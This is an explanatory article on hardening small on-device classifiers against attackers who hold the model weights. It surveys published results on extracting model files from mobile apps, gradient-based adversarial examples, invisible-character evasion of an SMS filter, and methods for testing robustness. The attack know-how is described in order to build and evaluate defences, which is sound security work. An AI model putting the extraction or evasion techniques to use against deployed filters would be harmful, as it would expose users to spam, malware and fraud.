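# Adversarial training of small on-device classifiers against attackers who hold the weights

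## What can an attacker do with the weights of an on-device classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a text message, to one of a fixed list of classes. An on-device classifier runs on the user's own phone, computer or embedded device, using a model file that comes with the app or the operating system. The file holds the network's architecture (which operations happen in which order) and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Phones use such models to separate promotional texts from other messages, or to identify plant diseases from pictures of leaves.

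Developers ship models to devices so that apps can give answers without a round trip to a server, keep personal data on the device, and work offline. Google lists these reasons in its documentation for LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), its software for running models on devices. LiteRT runs on phones, embedded Linux boards and microcontrollers, and Google reports on its *Build once, run everywhere* page that more than 250,000 applications use it.

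Most of these classifiers are small. A network for a microcontroller may have tens of thousands of weights. An image classifier from MobileNet, a family of networks designed for phones, has a few million, which take up a few megabytes at one byte each. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the models inside Apple's operating systems, reports 320 model files on a single iOS test device. One SMS filter in the collection takes up 1.42 MiB. Another model, which helps decide what the phone suggests to its owner, has a weight file of 208 bytes, enough for at most 52 numbers of 32 bits each.

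### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model classifies it wrongly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds that the altered input resembles the original by some measure of distance. Without that condition the task is trivial, since anyone can stop a classifier from seeing a cat by handing it a picture of a dog. A defence therefore names a perturbation set, meaning the changes it should withstand. For images the set usually contains everything within a distance ε of the original x:

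S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and δ is the change. Two ways of measuring δ dominate the research:

ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest single change, so a limit of ε lets an attacker change every pixel value by at most ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can spread the change across many pixels or concentrate it in a few. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same distance, √3 or about 1.73.

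Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated perturbation set. An attack searches for adversarial examples, and a weak one can miss some that exist, so measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true value but never lower. Researchers therefore use strong standard attacks such as PGD and AutoAttack.

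Text needs a different kind of perturbation set from images, because characters are discrete and can't be changed slightly the way pixel brightness can. An attacker can instead insert characters that the reader cannot see. In a test of 20 messages by Agyemang and colleagues, invisible characters reduced an SMS filter's accuracy from 100% to 35%. The sample is very small, but 13 more misclassified messages are hard to attribute to chance.

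Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and so can compute gradients, which show how much the model's error would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker can then find an adversarial example by changing the pixels in the directions that increase the error. A query-based attacker sees only the model's answers and has to estimate those directions by trying different inputs. A transfer attacker builds the example on a different model and hopes it also works on the target.

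NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers who know the training data as well as the model, so it would class someone with only a copied model file as a gray-box attacker. The difference matters little for fooling a trained classifier, because the attacker can compute the gradients from the weights. NIST also calls black-box attacks, which need little or no inside knowledge, the most practical kind. That ranking looks doubtful for phones, because anyone who installs the app also gets the model file.

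### Why the weights count as known

However a developer protects the model file, the device needs the weights in working form to run the classifier, and the attacker may own the device. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of research on mobile AI security, identifies this as the limit on hiding a model. The disguised model must still compute the original function, and someone can recover that function from the traces the computation leaves.

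Many developers do not protect the model file. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of those, 602 (41%) contained unprotected models. Using deliberately simple methods, they also recovered models from roughly two thirds of the protected apps they tested. Because apps often share a model, 18 recovered models affected 347 apps.

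Those figures are old, but newer ones from Apple's systems do not suggest that the practice has ended. Of 1,137 model files and bundles that Agyemang and colleagues examined, 368 held their weights in plain form. The others were not necessarily safer, because the automatic scan failed to recognise many decision-tree files, which the researchers then read with other software. Storing the weights at lower precision, as phone models often do, shrinks the file but makes it no harder to read. Compiling the network into program code does not guarantee protection either, since several efforts, including *NeuroDeX* (2025), have tried to decompile such programs.

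Extraction sometimes fails. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes a study of more than 200,000 Android apps in which advanced techniques that worked in the laboratory frequently failed on real apps. Huang and colleagues also count custom encryption as a serious obstacle. A given model may well stay secret for years, but its developer has no reliable way of knowing whether it has, and a single successful extraction is enough because nobody can recall a copied file. It is therefore prudent to evaluate the classifier as if the attacker has the weights, and to treat secrecy as a bonus.

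### What gradients add

Having the model file used to be of limited use to an attacker, because the software that runs models on phones only works forwards, from input to answer, and compiled models do not support computing gradients. Researchers therefore mostly attacked them indirectly, using a similar model. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, suspected that this understated the danger. They collected 244 compiled models from Google Play apps and built a tool, REOM, that converts such models into a form that supports gradients. REOM worked on 226 of them (92.6%), while existing tools had worked on 16. All 18 failures came from custom or outdated operations that REOM could not match.

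On the nine image classifiers for which the researchers had test data, the converted copy's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's. They attacked these nine models with gradients from the converted copy and, separately, by transfer from a similar public model that they had fine-tuned for the same task. The table shows, for four of the nine, the share of correctly classified images that a PGD attack then turned into errors.

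| Classifier | Attack built on | ℓ2 = 0.01 | ℓ2 = 0.1 | ℓ2 = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | converted copy | 89.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| | similar model | 4.6% | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Plants | converted copy | 72.3% | 80.4% | 99.9% |
| | similar model | 2.6% | 19.6% | 41.4% |
| Skin cancer | converted copy | 1.9% | 20.6% | 100% |
| | similar model | 0% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Sign language | converted copy | 0.6% | 31.1% | 100% |
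| | similar model | 0% | 2.7% | 12.4% |

At the largest budget, attacks using gradients made each of the nine models misclassify between 96% and 100% of the images, while transfer attacks succeeded on between 2% and 42%. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong answer, transfer attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, compared with 72% to 100% for attacks using gradients.

The paper's abstract presents the gain from having the weights more dramatically, as a rise in attack success from 10% to 89% with a perturbation a hundred times smaller. This is true of the ImageNet model but misleading about the rest, since more than 99% of attempts against the sign-language model failed at the same tiny perturbation budget. The advantage at equal budget is the safer finding, though its size depends on how good a substitute model the transfer attacker can find. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite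 a different indirect attack that averaged 66.6% success over ten real apps. Still, an attacker who has the weights does not depend on finding a good substitute.

### The threat model

From here on, we assume the attacker has a copy of the classifier, including its weights, and can work on it offline with unlimited tries. They change only the input. Every other user's device runs the same model.

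An attacker who has copied the model can work offline, which removes many of the protections a server provides and any reason to limit queries. A company that hosts its own model can count queries, slow down a suspicious client or replace the model overnight, so attackers try to use fewer queries. One attack on an Android malware detector, described in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, needed an average of 77 queries, while earlier methods needed more than 1,000.

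Because devices share the same model, an attacker can reuse a message that gets past one copy against all the others. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 iPadOS model files with their iOS counterparts and found each pair byte-for-byte identical. Three copies of the SMS filter, from different system images and a test device, gave exactly the same outputs when the researchers inserted the same invisible characters.

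An attacker who has the weights may not control the model's input. Huang and colleagues consider control of the input a stronger and less practical assumption than access to the model file, because a phone's owner normally decides what the model sees. They are surely right about an app that examines its owner's skin, since a stranger who knows every weight may still have no way to put an altered photograph in front of the camera. A spam filter, by contrast, receives inputs written by strangers. Agyemang and colleagues describe a remote attacker who only supplies messages or media as the weakest adversary they consider, but also the one who matters most for features of this kind. When an app checks a face or an identity card, the person holding the phone may have a reason to cheat.

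An attacker can also alter the model. On a jailbroken test device (one with the maker's restrictions removed), Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes of a weight file and flipped the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs. NIST treats control of the model and control of the test inputs as separate capabilities, and no training method can defend against someone who overwrites the trained weights. The damage is limited to devices that run the altered file, so a spammer who tampers with the filter on their own phone affects only their own inbox. The operating system and the app are responsible for preventing tampering. The threat model excludes it, along with the corruption of training data before the model ships.

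### Protecting the file and changing the model

Huang and colleagues sort the proposed defences for mobile models into obfuscation, authorisation, trusted hardware and watermarking. Obfuscation disguises the model's structure or weights. The obfuscation tool DynaMO cut the rate of weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52% and used 28.1% more memory. Authorisation binds the model to its app, so that a copied file gives poor answers without the right key. One such system, MMGuard, adds 449 milliseconds to start-up on average, and the attacker can also take apart the code that runs its checks.

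Trusted hardware runs some or all of the computation in an isolated part of the device, but phone developers still lack a widely adopted way to use it across different models and chips. A watermark lets an owner show that a suspect model is a stolen copy, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

All of these methods protect the file or the owner's claim to it. They can indirectly help reliability because, judging by the REOM figures, an attacker without gradients often does much worse. But once the weights leak, the classifier is as easy to fool as it would be without these protections. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered at each step to raise its current error, changes how the classifier itself responds, so any robustness it adds remains after a leak.

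Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on on-device security. Six of the 17 attack papers concern adversarial examples, but none of the 44 defence papers do. The review probably misses some relevant defence research, because it searched for terms such as "on-device inference" and "TinyML", which papers on the robust training of small networks in general may not contain.

Their review also cites a 2024 survey of microcontroller security by Huckelberry and colleagues, which found that masking, obfuscation and encrypted connections require too much computation for such chips, while adversarial training remains feasible. Adversarial training is feasible because the developer does the extra computation on their own machines before release. It doesn't increase the computation per input for a network of a given architecture and size.

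## How does adversarial training work, and how is the result tested?

Ordinary training searches for weights that keep a classifier's average loss small on the training examples. The loss grows as the classifier gives the correct class less probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. This objective covers only the training examples, so a network can do almost perfectly on it and still misclassify an image whose pixels differ from a training image by a few brightness steps.

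### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each example with the highest loss anywhere in its perturbation set:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct class, L for the loss and E for the average over examples. In the inner problem, the maximum, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer chooses weights that keep this highest loss small. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

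To improve the weights, the developer needs the gradient of the maximum loss over δ. Danskin's theorem lets the developer compute it by finding the worst δ, holding it fixed, and taking the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that point. The theorem requires a smooth loss and a true maximum. A neural network strictly meets neither condition, because its loss has kinks and the search for δ may stop at a local maximum.

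Mądry and colleagues therefore checked how much the local peaks differ. For a handful of test images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each. The peaks lay far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients won't find inputs with much higher loss than their own search does. The evidence came from only a few images, and they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well, as stronger attacks have since lowered their model's score by only a few points.

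### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x + b and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With the correct class y written as +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive whenever the answer is right. An attacker who may move each input value by ε can lower the margin by ε|wᵢ| through value i, by moving it against the sign of its weight. Therefore:

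worst-case margin = clean margin − ε Σ|wᵢ|

Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, with b = 0, and the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) has class +1. The clean margin is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0, and the absolute weights sum to 3.5. At ε = 0.3, the attacker moves the input to (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), which reduces the margin to 1.0 − 0.3 × 3.5 = −0.05 and flips the predicted label. At ε = 0.2, the margin would be 0.3 and the prediction would stay correct.

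An ε of 0.3 is a large change, but images have many more than three values, so much smaller changes to each value can add up. If the weights on the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image have an average absolute value of 0.01, their absolute values sum to about 30.7. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the margin then reduces the margin by about 0.96.

Adversarial training of this classifier is ordinary training with the worst-case margin in place of the clean one. Each weight wᵢ now lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, so training shrinks the weights that don't help enough to make up for it. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in their robust network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. The layer had become a set of brightness thresholds, which ignore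 any change too small to move a pixel across a threshold.

### PGD training step by step

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so calculating it once no longer gives the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. One round of training runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and shift every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
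2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has gone further than ε from the original or outside the valid brightness range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times in all.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then start again with the next batch.

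Steps 2 and 3 in one line, apart from the brightness range, are:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε )

The formula uses only the sign of the gradient with respect to δ, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately and the attacker may as well change every pixel by the full amount allowed.

Common settings are ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still used them, and Mądry and colleagues had earlier used seven steps of the same size. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the scale of 255 and the random shift takes it to 105. One step up takes it to 107, and a second would take it to 109, but the limit of 8 keeps it at 108. Ten steps cover a distance of 20, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16.

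The developer discards the altered images after each update because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer fool the network. Having to make new ones each time slows training, so ten-step training needs about eleven gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

### TRADES

PGD training never shows the network a clean image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant, TRADES, that keeps the clean image in the objective:

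min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term penalizes wrong answers on the clean image. The second penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered images, whatever the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

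TRADES divides robust errors into two kinds. Either the classifier gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the clean input right but has a decision boundary within ε of it. The first term of the formula targets the first kind of error, and the second term targets the second. The weight 1/λ, which other papers often call β, sets how much clean accuracy the developer will give up to push boundaries away from the data. At the extreme, a classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundaries, so it is perfectly stable but useless.

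Zhang and colleagues tested different values of the weight 1/λ by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. As they raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. Robust accuracy had already risen 18 points when 1/λ reached 1, with a loss of about four points of clean accuracy, and going from 1 to 5 added only six more points for a further loss of five. On the digits, raising 1/λ over the full range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

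### Overfitting in one step, and overfitting slowly

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) saves time by moving every pixel by ε in one step instead of taking ten small ones. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained this way scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that the failure depends on details. The networks below all had the same architecture, were trained on CIFAR-10 for ε = 8/255, and were tested against a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

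| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They named the collapse to zero catastrophic overfitting, which happens suddenly in the middle of training. They attributed it to the failing versions producing too narrow a range of alterations. Without a random start, for instance, FGSM moves each pixel by the full ε or not at all, so the network is never trained on anything in between. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the network's loss surface bends until the gradient at the original image no longer points towards the adversarial examples, which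 still exist. The one-step attack then fails to find them, so the training loss is very low and training no longer corrects the weakness.

Clean accuracy does not reveal this collapse, as the first row of the table shows. A developer has to run a PGD attack on a few training images at intervals and stop training when accuracy on the attacked images drops. Stopping in time raised the first version's accuracy under attack to 38.86%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 14 points. Fast training is still an active research problem, and *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging remedies for the collapse.

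PGD training has a slower problem, robust overfitting, in which the network fits the particular training images and their alterations at the expense of new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a CIFAR-10 network's error on attacked test images. The error reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Robust overfitting surprised people because ordinary deep networks can usually train for as long as one likes without harm.

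The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training rather than the end. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping had 43.2% error, matching the 43.4% published for TRADES, so part of the progress credited to newer methods came from stopping at a good time. They chose the stopping point using the test set, which makes their reported error slightly too low. A developer should choose it using a separate set of images.

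### What knowing the weights adds

The inner search computes its gradients from the network's current weights, so every update trains the network against an attacker who has the model file. If the true worst-case loss at an input is small, no allowed change to that input can cause an error, however much the attacker knows. The search can miss the worst change, and low loss on training images doesn't ensure low loss on a user's own images, but both problems would exist even if the weights were secret.

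Leaking the weights still makes a robustly trained network easier to attack, because some adversarial examples remain and the weights help an attacker find them. Two sets of CIFAR-10 results, both at a limit of 8 brightness steps, show how much the weights help. In both sets, the transfer attacks come from other adversarially trained networks.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Wide ResNet (Mądry and colleagues) | ResNet-18 (Li and colleagues) |
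|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 82.50% |
| PGD built on another network | 64.2% | 63.25% to 65.21% |
| PGD built on the network itself | 50.0% | 51.53% |
| Strongest attack reported | 45.8% | 48.04% |

Having the target's own weights added 14.2 points to the seven-step PGD attack on the wide ResNet. Li and colleagues tried three substitute networks against their ResNet-18, and having the real weights added between 11.7 and 13.7 points. The most effective substitute was a MobileNetV2, a phone-sized network, so a transfer attacker doesn't need much computing power. The gap barely changed in the nine years between the two papers, but neither paper measured it with a phone-sized network as the target, where it could be different.

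A transfer attacker needs a substitute model that is itself robust. When Mądry and colleagues built the attack on an undefended copy of their network, the robust network's accuracy was still 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean inputs.

In the same experiments, however, a wide ResNet with ordinary training fell to 0.0% accuracy under PGD examples built on a separately trained copy, so hiding its weights would not have protected it. Transfer succeeded less often against the phone models that Zhou and colleagues attacked, on at most 42% of images. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues had only a similar public model to build their examples on, while Mądry and colleagues gave their attacker a copy with the target's own architecture and training data.

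### How a test goes wrong

All these scores are upper limits on accuracy under attack, and the simplest way to overstate that accuracy is to stop the attack too soon. Increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered the wide ResNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. On the digits, accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against the best of 20 runs of 100 steps.

Wong and colleagues used an exhaustive method to compute the exact robust accuracy of one very small digit network. At ε = 0.1 it was 96.7%, close to the 97.66% estimated with PGD, so a thorough attack on a well-behaved network can give a good estimate of robust accuracy.

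A greater danger in testing is gradient masking, which is any property of a network that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can arise by accident. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and eventually the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network whose outputs were so extreme that this happened almost everywhere. An improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a fuller set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing all the network's outputs by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of its answers.

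Masking can also come from an operation that has no useful gradient. Rounding is the standard example, because its output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way around this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards, rounding included, to get its output, but computes the gradient with a smooth operation that behaves similarly in place of the original. Rounding can be left out of the gradient calculation altogether, since a rounded value is close to the original. Each step is slightly off, but the errors matter little over many steps.

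Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and related methods to attack nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the network less robust because the network had trained against a weak attack. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences whose claims held up.

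A tester should be suspicious when attacks don't behave as expected. An attack with no size limit should always succeed, since it can replace the picture with another one. An attack that takes several steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step. An attacker with the weights should do better than an attacker without them, and if a transfer attack or a random search does better than an attack using the gradients, the gradients are probably misleading.

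### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune anything. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss
- the same search on a loss made of ratios between outputs, which rescaling can't flatten
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
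- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help

An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost three points and ended at 44.04%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left that network at 53.10% when run alone. It is a healthy sign that this attack was weaker than the gradient-based ones.

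AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but it can also overstate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a separate "best known" figure wherever someone has found a stronger attack. One such entry uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps whenever the set of kept values changes. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.44%, while the best of the three gradient attacks left it at 32.34% and FAB didn't fool the network on a single image. The gap between Square Attack and the gradient attacks was a sign that 18.50% might still be too high. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and the score fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack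 now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. The operation suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. Under AutoAttack, the modified network scored 75.28%, which would have been the best score on the CIFAR-10 board, while the same network without the addition scored 73.71%. BPDA lowered the modified network's score to 73.10%, which erased the apparent gain. A second network with the MeanSparse addition fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the original network's 71.07%.

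### Testing the model that ships

Phone models often run on 8-bit integers, which conversion software produces by rounding the trained network's weights and intermediate values. This rounding throughout the model defeats naive gradient attacks. If a tester ran PGD directly on the integer version with true gradients, those gradients would be zero, and the classifier would look almost perfectly robust.

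The robust accuracy that matters is that of the converted file, because both users and attackers have that file. Results from the original network may not carry over, since conversion changes the outputs slightly and can push an image near a decision boundary to the other side.

RobustBench has no ready-made test for such a model. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with zero gradients because, of the attacks that work on them, BPDA needs tailoring to each model and gradient-free search tends to be weaker. Developers therefore have to assemble their own test. A sensible test would run the integer model forwards and take gradients from the original network, as if rounding changed nothing. It would also include Square Attack with many restarts and adversarial examples built entirely on the original network. Square Attack may struggle because an 8-bit output has only 256 levels, so a small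 improvement may not show. The altered images should use whole-number brightness values, as image files do, and an image should count as robustly classified only if the shipped file classifies every altered version correctly.

Testing can be slow, but Athalye and colleagues argue against cutting the number of attack steps to save time, because a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

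## Why does robustness need a larger network than accuracy?

In a simple example, class A has points in the plane at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 1). The horizontal line y = 0.5 separates the classes, so a linear classifier with three adjustable numbers (two weights and an offset) gets every point right.

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.6, each point becomes a square of side 1.2, and the classifier has to give the same correct answer throughout each square. No straight line can separate class A's squares from class B's. The points (0, 0.6) and (4, 0.6) lie in class A's squares, so a separating line would need both of them on A's side, along with their midpoint, (2, 0.6). But (2, 0.6) lies in class B's square, which runs from y = 0.4 to y = 1.6.

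A classifier that answers B when 1 − |x − 2| is positive, and A when it is negative, handles all three squares. The expression is at least 0.4 throughout B's square and at most −0.4 throughout A's. A network can compute it with two ReLU units, a standard building block that outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of its inputs:

|x − 2| = max(0, x − 2) + max(0, 2 − x)

This network has nine adjustable numbers instead of three. One ReLU unit wouldn't be enough, because its decision boundary is still a single straight line.

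Whether robustness needs a larger network depends on ε. When ε is below 0.5, the line y = 0.5 separates the squares as well as the points, so the network doesn't need to be larger. When ε is above 1, the squares of the two classes overlap and no classifier of any size is robust. Robustness requires a more complicated boundary only when ε is between 0.5 and 1.

### Growing and shrinking the network

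Mądry and colleagues drew a similar picture to explain why a robust classifier should need more capacity, meaning the ability to represent complicated functions. They tested the idea on the MNIST digits. Their smallest network had a convolutional layer with 2 filters, a second with 4, and a hidden layer of 64 units, for a total of about 13,000 weights. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and hidden units, which roughly quadrupled the number of weights each time. They trained each size on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images, with ε = 0.3.

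Small networks could learn to read the digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image, which is right about one time in ten. Larger networks had lower loss on PGD images. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the published graph as showing that robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights, then rises slowly to about 95% at 3 million.

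*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested the effect of network size on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by multiplying the number of filters in every layer of the Inception v3 network by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The largest network had roughly sixteen times as many weights as the smallest. Because larger networks were also more accurate on clean images, the paper measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. With adversarial training, this ratio rose consistently with size and came close to 1 at double width, but without it the ratio was highest at an intermediate size.

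This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kurakin and colleagues trained and mostly tested with one-step attacks. Their standard-size network was 73.5% accurate when a one-step attack moved each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, but only 29.1% accurate when the attack took several steps. Under multi-step attacks, the trend with size had exceptions, and no network came near a ratio of 1. They also tried training on multi-step examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that seeing one might take much larger models.

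### Fitting the training set with room to spare

A network interpolates a training set if it labels every example correctly. It interpolates robustly if it also gives each example's label to every point within distance δ of that example. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) compares the capacity that the two tasks require. It measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

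A family of networks with a VC dimension of order n log n is enough for ordinary interpolation of any n points. Gao and colleagues proved that a family needs a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the number of input values, to robustly interpolate every set of n points more than 2δ apart with every possible labelling.

A short construction shows where the factor d comes from. Two balls of radius δ, one for each class, almost touch, and d points lie very close to the gap, one along each axis. Rotating the pair of balls about the gap can place any subset of the points inside the first ball and the rest inside the second. A family of classifiers that labels every such pair correctly can therefore label the d points in all 2^d ways. With n/2 pairs placed far apart, it can label nd/2 points in every way.

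At a fixed depth, a network's VC dimension grows only slightly faster than its number of weights, so robust interpolation of n examples in d dimensions takes on the order of nd weights, while ordinary interpolation takes on the order of n. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. Yet the largest digit network of Mądry and colleagues withstood strong attacks on most new digits with only about 3 million weights. Real digits are much easier than the worst case because their labels follow patterns. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a malware detector that uses yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a permission, because the proof places examples anywhere in continuous space.

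### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke moved from worst-case data to random data. Their measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a function's output per unit of ℓ2 distance in its input. If the output is 0.5 away from the decision threshold and L is 1, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.5 to change the answer. For a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples more closely than the noise should allow, they proved, up to constants and logarithms:

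L ≥ √(nd / p)

The proof has three steps.

1. Fix a single function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions its output is nearly constant over most inputs, so the chance that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters of reasonable size can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ in any way that matters.
3. For one of them to match the labels by luck, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

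With 784 input values and as many parameters as examples, L is at least about 28, ignoring constants. Lowering this bound to 1 takes 784 times as many parameters. The bound holds for any model with p parameters, however it was produced, so it also applies to a network compressed from a larger one.

The law depends on several assumptions. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the near-constancy used in step 1, which holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere or cube. Part of each label must be noise, since otherwise a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly. The model must also fit some of that noise, so Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law may not apply if a developer stops training early.

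They also applied the law to real data, an exercise they called highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they replaced d with an effective dimension. For MNIST, values between 15 and 150 give one to ten million parameters, close to the size at which robust networks start to work. For ImageNet they arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters, thousands of times the size of a MobileNet. That figure assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but one estimate they cite is about 40. With 14 million images, an effective dimension of 40 would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, within the range of robust networks that already existed when they wrote. The law therefore gives little guidance on how large a robust image classifier has to be.

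The isoperimetry argument is even less useful for malware. An app's features are far from independent, so isoperimetry is doubtful, and ℓ2 distance poorly describes what an attacker can do, which is to add harmless code while keeping the harmful part working. If the attacker can only add features, a linear detector in which no feature lowers the malware score is immune to the attack. This detector is no larger than any other linear detector, though it may well be less accurate.

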